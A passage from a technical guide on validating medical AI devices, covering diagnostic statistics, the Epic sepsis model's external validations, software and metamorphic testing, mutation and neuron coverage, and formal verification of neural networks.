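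Suppose the pneumothorax team wants an unflagged X-ray to have at most a 0.25% chance of showing a collapsed lung. At 2% prevalence, the negative likelihood ratio must be below 0.123. The device meets this goal, with a ratio of 0.06/0.90, or 0.067, and a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.10 in the 1,500-image test set. A device that just met the 90% and 85% limits would have a ratio of 0.118, only slightly below the maximum. In an emergency department where 10% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the ratio would have to be below 0.023. The example device would leave a risk of 0.7% after a negative result there, nearly three times the acceptable level.

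One of the FDA's examples shows that separate limits for sensitivity and specificity can be stricter than the clinical aim requires. A test for human papillomavirus has to separate women whose five-year risk of cervical disease is at most 0.25% from those whose risk is at least 1%, starting from an average of 0.5%. In the example data, it finds 32 of 35 cases and clears 975 of 1,572 healthy women. It meets both likelihood-ratio goals with statistical significance. But DxGoals also derives separate goals of about 67% for sensitivity and for specificity, and the test's specificity is only 62%. Its high sensitivity makes up for the false alarms in the likelihood ratios, but can't when specificity has its own goal.

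DxGoals doesn't decide what risk is acceptable, and the FDA's caveat about the tools in its catalogue applies to it too.

### Checking calibration

A device that only compares a score with a threshold can work well even if the score is poorly calibrated. Calibration matters when a doctor reads the score as a probability or a hospital uses the score to choose its own threshold.

Prevalence affects calibration too. If 20% of the training X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a well-calibrated score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of a collapsed lung in similar data. At 2% prevalence, the same image has only a 7.5% chance of showing one. A developer can correct the score by dividing its odds by about 12, provided that the X-rays are otherwise alike.

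The first check compares the sum of the scores with the number of actual cases. If the scores on 15,000 X-rays add up to 600 but only 300 show a collapsed lung, the model predicts twice as many cases as there are. Errors can cancel out in the totals, so the second check groups X-rays with similar scores. Suppose 200 X-rays score about 0.3 and 45 of them show a collapse. The observed share is 22.5%, with an interval of 17% to 29%, so the scores in that range are too high. The third check fits a line between the log-odds of the scores and the log-odds of the outcome. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the high scores are too high and the low ones too low, which is a common result of overfitting. The FDA's catalogue includes Calzone, a program for evaluating calibration.

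### Hospitals that supplied no training data

An external test uses patients from hospitals whose data was not used for training or tuning. The developer freezes the model and its threshold before the test, then reports each hospital's results separately. Suppose the 300 collapsed lungs come from three new hospitals with 100 each, and the device finds 98, 97 and 87. The total is still 282, which passes, but the confidence interval for the third hospital runs from 79% to 92%. Results from three hospitals are also weak evidence of how the device will perform at a fourth, however many patients each one supplies.

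The best-known external test of a medical model is that of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied no training data, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

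In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the tool's lower accuracy on its labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently.

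Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

The threshold doesn't explain the result. It was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases this one missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A better argument is that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. But it flagged about 38 patients for each of them, and the study can't show how many of the 183 would have been treated sooner. The point about tuning was reasonable, and only later studies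 could test it.

| Evaluation | Version | Where | AUC per hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | Michigan | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues, 2024 | First | Michigan | 0.62 before sepsis criteria were met, 0.47 before treatment |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | First | 11 sites, pooled | 0.65 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, tuned locally | Four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |
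| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second, not tuned locally | Three hospitals near Boston | 0.86 |

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether doctors could learn anything new from the first version's scores. Its AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The shorter records that remained may explain part of the last drop. Even so, much of the apparent accuracy came from patients whom doctors had already begun to treat.

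*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the first version, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. A hospital can't use that interval to predict its own AUC, because 5 of the 11 sites fell outside it. In one of the studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The pool also includes both Michigan studies, whose dates overlap, so it probably counts some patients twice.

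Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done so. The new version performed better than the old one at all four. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. One system had higher specificity than another (96% against 88%), yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis (20% against 26%), because the condition was less common there (1.8% of encounters against 6.4%).

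All four systems had tuned the model, so we can't tell from the 2026 study how much tuning helped. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 without tuning, in different hospitals and patients. That suggests Epic's changes to the model itself account for much of the improvement, but confirming this would require comparing the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

### What transfers from diagnostic-test statistics

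Statisticians developed most of the methods in this section for blood tests and scans. Confidence intervals, sample-size formulas and likelihood ratios apply unchanged to learned models because they use only the results and the true diagnoses. The advice to fix the limit in advance also applies unchanged, but other practices need more thought before they are used with learned models.

The Epic sepsis model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. A study can evaluate it per patient, using each patient's highest score, or per score, checking whether sepsis followed each one within a few hours. Tuttle and colleagues did both on the same hospitalisations. Per patient, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for each true one. Per score, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy,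 partly because it ignores early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. The size of the gap is uncertain, since Wong and colleagues found a much smaller one in 2026, with per-score AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. A nurse who answers each alert needs the per-score figures, but a team deciding which patients to put on a watch list can use the per-patient ones.

Diagnostic studies should also account for patients who get no usable result. The second Epic model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the 2026 study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or 42% of all cases. Likewise, an X-ray that the pneumothorax device fails to score should count as unflagged.

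Developers may also want to recheck only the cases where the model and the label disagree. Suppose a panel reviews the device's 18 misses and decides that 6 of them were not collapsed lungs after all. The sensitivity rises from 94% to 96%, but nobody has looked for similar mistakes among the 282 detections. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution, and the FDA guidance gives an example of its problems. A fair review would also include a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree.

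### Failures too rare to measure

If a device makes no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. If one error occurs, the number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

How practical this is depends on how hard each case is to obtain. Completing 10,000 test transfers with no flag on the wrong X-ray, as required, shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 3,300, but a computer can run another 20,000 transfers overnight. At ten collapsed lungs a day, the hospital would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 cases. The requirement for ruling patients out is looser, at most 10 misses in 3,650 cases a year, but showing that a device meets it would still take about 1,100 cases with no misses. A device with a true miss rate of only 1 in 1,000 would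 pass that test about a third of the time.

Two papers from 1993 made the general argument about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the failure rates required of systems such as flight controls. A single system would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show, at 95% confidence, fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation. If all an observer knows about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, there is roughly an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Both arguments apply to learned models, and both assume that conditions in use match those in the test. Distribution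 shift can undermine that assumption.

Combining two checks avoids the problem only if they fail independently. If a model and a radiologist each miss 1 collapsed lung in 100, their combined miss rate is 1 in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but still 1 in 100 if they miss the same patients. With independence, a hospital would seem to need only a few hundred cases to test each. But independence is unlikely for X-rays, since a thin rim of air is hard for both to see. Butler and Finelli rejected multiplying failure rates in this way for software with several independently written versions, because nobody can show by testing that the versions fail independently.

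## Software testing methods applied to learned models

An accuracy test treats the device as a single unit that turns an X-ray into a flag. Most of the device's program is ordinary code that reads the image file, scales the brightness, shrinks the picture to the size the network expects, compares the score with the threshold and sends the flag to the worklist. A programmer can specify each of these steps exactly, so the usual software tests work on them. The network's weights have no such specification, so testers have had to adapt their methods.

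### The code around the model

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The manufacturer writes software requirements, verifies each unit of code, tests the units together and then as a whole system, controls changes, and investigates reported problems. The standard does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software (IEC, 2006). Following it therefore produces evidence for verification only.

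IEC 62304 sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause, and requires more work for the higher classes. When classifying software, manufacturers must assume it will fail, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, so they can't claim a lower class because their model is accurate. A draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, as NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports. In July 2026 the Johner Institute thought publication might slip to 2029, so developers still work to the 2006 text as amended in 2015.

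| Activity | Ordinary code | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | An exact expected output for each function | No separately specified units to test |
| Review | Read every line | Read the training code and the data preparation |
| Traceability | Link each requirement to code and a test | Link each requirement to a test and a data set |
| Version control | Source files and library versions | Also the data, training settings, random seed and weights file |
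| Problem resolution | Fix the defect and rerun the tests | Retrain, then compare both versions on every test X-ray |

### An X-ray stored as a negative

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows greyscale to be stored in two ways. The lowest pixel value means black in a file tagged MONOCHROME2 and white in a file tagged MONOCHROME1 (DICOM, 2026). If a program ignores the tag, the network receives a photographic negative, in which the trapped air beside a collapsed lung is white instead of black.

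Jodogne (2017) reported in *Bad interpretation of photometric interpretation "MONOCHROME1"* that the image server Orthanc treated the MONOCHROME1 and MONOCHROME2 tags as synonyms. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) reports inverting the MONOCHROME1 files in a collection of medical images before training on it. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for drafting radiology reports, warns that skipping this correction produces no error message.

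A unit test detects the fault in milliseconds. The tester makes a file with three pixels, 0, 1,000 and 4,095, and tags it MONOCHROME1. On a scale that ends at 4,095, the reading function should return 4,095, 3,095 and 0. The faulty function returns the values unchanged, so it fails the test. Somebody has to know about the tag to write this test, so the requirement should list every greyscale type the device accepts, and the team should trace each one to a test. An integration test can then check the whole chain. The tester saves one X-ray in both forms and confirms that the device gives both files the same score.

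An accuracy test would probably miss a fault in how the device reads image files. Suppose 1% of the hospital's X-rays come from an old machine that stores images as negatives, and the fault cuts sensitivity on those from 94% to 47%. Overall sensitivity drops by about half a point, or one or two more missed cases per 300 positives. The test can't detect the fault if the developer converted the test images with a separate script, because the device's own reading code never ran. The developer should run the original files through the finished product.

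In January 2026, *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* described a chest X-ray program that inverts MONOCHROME1 files "so that the lung fields appear bright". Lungs are dark in a normal display. The mistake may be only in the wording, but a reader can't tell. A published unit test would have shown whether the code was also wrong.

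Some teams add a check at run time. The system in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence model for pneumonia from chest radiography* uses a small network, the Invert Checker, to detect incoming images with inverted grayscale. This can help when the metadata tag that records inversion is wrong. But the checker is also a learned model whose error rate must be measured, whereas reading the tag adds no error.

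### Checking the converted model

Engineers often alter a trained network before putting it on a device. To save memory and time, they may convert it to another software format or store its weights less precisely. In *Verification and Validation for AI*, a blog post from the software company MathWorks, García converted a pneumonia network's weights from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 different values. The file shrank to a quarter of its size, and accuracy on the test data fell by 0.7%. The demonstration used what García calls a toy data set, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how other networks would perform after conversion.

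Like a retrained model, a converted model can have similar accuracy to the original but give different answers for individual patients. The team should therefore compare the two versions X-ray by X-ray, on the processor that the device will use. It can require, for example, that no score moves by more than 0.01 and that the flag changes on fewer than 1 X-ray in 1,000. This comparison needs no labels, because the original model's output serves as the oracle, and a month of the hospital's X-rays supplies 15,000 cases. If no flag changes on any of them, the true rate of flag changes is probably below 1 in 5,000. The comparison should start from the image files, since the device may shrink pictures with a different library from the one used in training. The accuracy figures in the manufacturer's documents should come from the converted version.

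The software that runs neural networks can also contain bugs. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in three widely used packages by changing the structure of 17 models in ways that have a known effect on the output. A manufacturer that updates such a package should repeat this kind of test even if the model's weights have not changed.

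### Metamorphic testing

Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs without an oracle, according to *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software*. The tester runs the program on an ordinary input and on a second input made from it by a known change, then checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route through a large road network, but does know that the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the one from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, it has a bug.

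The drain-pasting test was a metamorphic test, since adding a drain to an X-ray without a collapsed lung should not produce a flag. The table gives three more metamorphic relations for the pneumothorax device. The tolerances are invented, and a team would derive its own from the hazard analysis.

| Change | Expected result | When the relation is medically false |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the X-ray by two degrees | The flag changes on at most 1 X-ray in 1,000 | The rotation pushes the top of the lung out of the frame, and with it a thin rim of air |
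| Mirror the X-ray | The score moves by at most 0.05 | The position of the heart matters to the diagnosis |
| Take a later X-ray of the same patient, with a wider rim of air | The score falls by at most 0.01 | A doctor has inserted a drain in between |

The second relation can fail even though a collapsed left lung is as urgent as a collapsed right one. Air under pressure can push the heart towards the other side of the chest, and mirroring a healthy X-ray puts the heart on the right, which could be a sign that this has happened. A slightly higher score for the mirrored image may therefore reflect real medical knowledge. The third relation fails because the device is meant for untreated patients, and a patient with a drain no longer needs priority.

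Suppose an X-ray scores 0.62 and its mirror image 0.41, with the threshold at 0.5. If the relation holds for this patient, one of the two classifications must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which. The team can sort such violations by machine and posture and give the 50 largest to a radiologist. Passing is weak evidence by itself, because a model that scored every X-ray zero would satisfy all three relations.

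### Metamorphic tests on clinical records

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, drafted 12 metamorphic relations for models that predict death, deterioration or sepsis in intensive care. In one, a rise in blood lactate into the range of septic shock must not lower the predicted risk of death. They have not yet run these, but they tried five similar relations on three simple models of heart disease, using 61 test patients. They set a tolerance of 0.01 for relations that specify the direction of a change and 0.05 for relations that require no change.

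| Change to the patient's record | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years older | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure up by 15 | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol up by 30 | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression up by 1 | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | 87% | 64% | 28% |

Each percentage is the share of patients for whom the model broke the relation. The models' AUCs, which ranged from 0.849 to 0.900, did not indicate a problem.

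These rates do not all represent faults. Men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women, so the last relation is medically false, and a model that ignored sex would probably be worse. Wu and colleagues plan to have two or three intensive-care doctors review each relation in the main study, but no clinician had reviewed these five relations.

More surprisingly, all three models treated greater ST depression, a change in the heart tracing that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood, as reassuring for most patients. The labels may have been reversed. In the original records, 139 of the 303 patients (46%) had heart disease, but Wu and colleagues give a positive rate of 54.5%, close to the share without it. A widely circulated copy of the data codes the two outcomes in reverse. If the models were really predicting good health, their scores should fall as ST depression rises. The AUC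 can't reveal this, because a model trained and tested on reversed labels ranks patients just as well. If the labels were reversed, the relation exposed a real fault in the study's data preparation rather than in the models.

The researchers also planted a fault by making every blood pressure negative, and reported that metamorphic testing detected it while the AUC barely changed. An ordinary range check had actually caught the fault. It rejected all 61 patients, since a pressure of −115 is below its minimum of 80, so the blood-pressure relation never ran. The stable AUC was also accurate, because the researchers had retrained the models on the negative values and the models had adapted to them. A more realistic test would reverse the sign only after training.

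Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Jaganathan and colleagues examined language models that assign billing codes to clinical notes. Such models may give different answers to the same question, so testing them requires repeated runs.

### Fuzzing with realistic changes

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or damaged inputs. It works on the device's file-reading code as on any other software. A script cuts files short, deletes tags or puts text where a number belongs. The device must mark each unreadable X-ray as unscored instead of crashing or giving it a score of zero.

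Random pixels would reveal little about the weights, because no hospital produces such images. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for tests that mean something in the setting where the model will work. For the pneumothorax model, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Measure how much brightness, noise, blur and tilt vary in a month of the hospital's X-rays.
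2. Draw a random value for each from those ranges and apply them all to a test X-ray.
3. Run the model and record whether the flag changes.
4. If it does, undo the changes one at a time to find out which of them matters.
5. Ask a radiologist whether the altered image is still readable.

Twenty variants of each of 300 X-rays make 6,000 tests but only 300 independent cases. Fuzzing can find a harmful combination but can't show that none exists. That would require a proof covering all inputs.

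In 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland altered hand X-rays to test a model that estimates children's bone age. The model had done well on two collections of more than 1,200 images each, one of them from an outside source, according to Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*. The researchers rotated, flipped or inverted the images, moved the marker, or changed the brightness or contrast. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports clinically significant errors on the altered images, a weakness that the test on outside images had not revealed.

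Inversion arguably belongs in a different test. Radiologists sometimes invert a chest X-ray on purpose, and *The diagnostic value of grey-scale inversion technique in chest radiography* (Ledda, Silva and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this helps them, in a study of 507 patients. A network doesn't need to read inverted images if the preprocessing code corrects every negative. Likewise, *CheXphoto* (2020) offers more than 10,000 photographs and simulated photographs of chest X-rays, which suit a product that reads pictures taken with a phone, but the pneumothorax device receives its files directly from the X-ray machine.

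### Combinations of patients and scanners

Many software faults appear only when two settings occur together, and few require three or more. Combinatorial testing therefore covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination. The pneumothorax test set has 72 combinations of machine, posture, age band and sex, but 12 well-chosen ones include every pair at least once. These pairs include a portable machine with a patient lying down, and a portable machine with a patient over 80.

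For the file-reading code, one X-ray per combination is enough, since the code either handles the file or fails. Estimating a model's miss rate takes many patients per combination. At 40 collapsed-lung cases per combination, 12 combinations require 480 cases and all 72 require 2,880. The smaller plan is feasible but may not include a patient who is over 80, lying down and X-rayed on a portable machine. If that group appears in the hazard analysis, the team should add it as a thirteenth combination. The team also has to find real patients who match each combination, since it can't set characteristics such as age as it would a program's settings.

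Researchers have tried to derive the attributes from the images. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second network compresses each image into a short list of features, and the tester counts which combinations of features the test set contains. The paper reports that this count correlates strongly with finding faults. A doctor may not recognise the features, though, so a missing combination may not suggest which patients' images to collect.

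### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. An engineer plants a small fault in a program, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on this altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, they would probably also miss a real mistake of the same kind.

To apply mutation testing to a learned model, an engineer introduces a fault into the training data or procedure and retrains the model. Suppose a team removes half of the untreated patients from the training set of the first pneumothorax device, and sensitivity for untreated patients falls from 75% to 60%. On the original test set, the retrained model, or mutant, finds 79 of 80 treated patients and 12 of 20 untreated ones, or 91% overall. The mutant survives because it still meets the 90% limit. Its survival would have shown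 the team that the test set held too few untreated patients. A test set without chest drains would kill the mutant, because its sensitivity for untreated patients is 60%.

Copies of a network differ even when trained on identical data, so the team should train perhaps ten with the fault and ten without, and count a mutant as killed only if the two groups differ by more than copies within a group normally do. Mutation testing therefore takes a lot of computation for large networks.

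Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a program that imitates common developer mistakes, to produce 101 mutants (versions with a planted fault) of a network that classifies small photographs. The standard test set detected 44 of them. Some of the other 57 may have been harmless, because not every planted fault changes what a network does. With the negative blood pressures, for example, the retrained models worked about as well as before.

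Mutation testing can also rate metamorphic relations. Jafari and Nadeem (2024), in *Measuring Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations for Image Processing Using Mutation Testing*, planted faults in image-processing code and counted how many each relation detected. Mutants represent only the kinds of mistake that the tool imitates, so their claim that the mutants cover all the faults in the system is too strong. But a team could easily plant the greyscale fault and a few others in its own code, and drop any relation that detects none of them.

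### Neuron coverage

Programmers also judge tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A line that no test has run may hide a defect. The measure is nearly useless for a network, because a single X-ray runs almost every line of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead, the small units that make up a network. Each neuron produces a number for each input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. For a chosen threshold t,

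neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how neuron coverage depends on the activation threshold, using a network of six neurons. With a threshold of 0, one input takes four neurons above it, so coverage is 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, the same input takes only one neuron above it, and coverage is 17%.

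The DeepXplore program alters an image until several networks trained for the same task give different outputs. It also tries to activate neurons that no earlier image activated. The difference in outputs serves as the test oracle, since at least one of the networks must be wrong.

The results depended heavily on the network and the threshold. *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons. Judged by neuron coverage, 25 X-rays might therefore count as a thorough test of the pneumothorax model even if every patient had already been treated with a chest drain.

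Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage improves a test set. They took two algorithms that make small, calculated changes to an image so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that favors changes that activate more neurons. Using eight networks for digits, small photographs and driving, they produced 2,095 test sets and compared each set's coverage with three qualities. For each quality, the table shows how many of the 64 results fell into each of two groups.

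| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over the possible answers | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher neuron coverage usually went with worse tests or made little difference to their quality. However, their study counted only deliberately disturbed images as defects and included no medical data. They warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they do not call it useless.

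*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that coverage-guided tools find errors because they search for changes that disrupt the network, regardless of the coverage they reach. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided tool. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that these networks did not improve as coverage rose.

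A 2023 measure scores a test set by the variance of the neurons' outputs instead of using a threshold. Kim and colleagues showed that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the test set still contains the first two. The measure's inventors had proposed ignoring any image that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order in which images are added, by as much as 10% in one experiment.

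Kim and colleagues recommend judging a coverage measure by whether it rises as a test set gets better at exposing real or planted faults. Until neuron coverage has been shown to do this on medical images, a developer who reports 98% coverage gives a hospital almost no reason to trust the device. It would be more useful to report the number of untreated patients in the test set and the share of planted faults the set exposed.

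## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification uses calculation to cover all the mixtures of brightness, noise and tilt that fuzzing can only sample. An engineer defines a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A program then proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it doesn't (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

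A trained network is a fixed formula, so its properties can be proved. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

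h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  
y = h1 − h2

At the input (1.0, 0.5), the hidden units equal 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is 1.0. The output must stay above 0.7 when each input changes by up to 0.1.

The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit in turn. The first input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so h1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and h2 between 0.3 and 0.7. The output then lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, and the proof fails because 0.6 is below 0.7.

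The network still meets the requirement. The output could be 0.6 only if x1 were 0.9 in the first unit and 1.1 in the second, but both units receive the same x1. An exact analysis keeps the formulas instead of reducing them to ranges. Both sums are positive throughout the region, so ReLU changes nothing, and the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2. This lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which proves the requirement.

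Interval bounds are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a true one. A developer who gets "not proved" from an incomplete method therefore can't tell whether the network is at fault. A complete method always settles the question, given enough time.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In 40 checks, interval bounds proved no properties. An approximate method that tracks which quantities depend on the same input proved 19, averaging less than a second per check. The exact version proved 17 and reached the limit of 15 minutes per check on another 17, so a complete method can prove less in practice than an incomplete one.

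Both of the better methods use star sets, which describe a region as a starting point plus variable multiples of fixed direction vectors. In the example, the inputs are (1.0, 0.5) + a(1, 0) + b(0, 1), with a and b between −0.1 and 0.1. Passing this description through the network gives an output of 1.0 + 2b. The terms in a cancel out, and interval bounds could not capture this cancellation.

### When a unit can be on or off

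The exact calculation was easy because both hidden units stayed positive. If each input may move by 0.3 instead, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the second unit is sometimes zero and there are two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the output is 2x2, which is at least 0.4. If x1 is smaller than x2, the output is x1 + x2, which is above 1.4 because x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 is larger. The lowest possible output is therefore 0.4, while interval bounds give −0.2.

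Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Complete methods differ in how they avoid checking every case.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It first treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated numbers. It then corrects the units that break the ReLU rule, and splits into cases only where corrections aren't enough.

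Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided unit a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. If the unit's sum z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four inequalities describe its output h exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ U·d,  h ≤ z − L(1 − d)

The constraints force the output h of a ReLU unit to equal its input z when the binary variable d is 1, and to be zero when d is 0. A general-purpose optimiser then searches for the lowest output of the network. If that output satisfies the requirement, the search amounts to a proof. If not, the optimiser returns an input that violates the requirement.

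Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller and smaller pieces and applies a quick method to each. In the original example, interval bounds put the output at no less than 0.8 minus the width of the range of x1, and the proof needs this bound to be above 0.7. The full range has a width of 0.2, which gives 0.6. Cutting the range in half gives exactly 0.7 for each half, which is not enough. Cutting it into quarters gives 0.75 for each quarter, which completes the proof.

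The program alpha-beta-CROWN combines this idea with better bounds. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it bounds each layer with linear formulas, adjusts the formulas to tighten the bounds, and adds each on-or-off decision as a further constraint. It runs these calculations on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. It won the 2025 competition, in which seven tools completed the evaluation.

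### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP gives every team the same problems and hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 25 sets of problems, and the table shows the range of sizes. Parameters are the network's weights and similar internal numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
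| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet-16, ordinary photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems posed, and a tool may solve only a few of the problems in a set. Difficulty depends on the property as much as on the network. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The lattice networks can have millions of parameters, but only two of their inputs vary.

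Verification tools performed unevenly in tests by Tumlin and colleagues. Their tool and a commercial one each proved all 25 properties of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, even when every pixel could change by 8 of 255 grey levels. Neither tool proved any property on 30 problems from another set of image networks. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) cite a capacity of 68 million nodes for the solver Marabou, but the dosing network they verified with it has only 192 hidden units.

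Transformers, which many newer image models use, are even harder to verify. The alpha-beta-CROWN team deliberately made the competition's vision transformers shallow and narrow, and these models classify only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. Tumlin and colleagues' tool can't yet handle the attention layers that define a transformer. A hospital should therefore ask which network a developer verified, since a proof about a reduced version doesn't apply to the product.

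### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior, so it works on networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. The device makes many copies of an X-ray, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the top answer with probability p, no change to the X-ray smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

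R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

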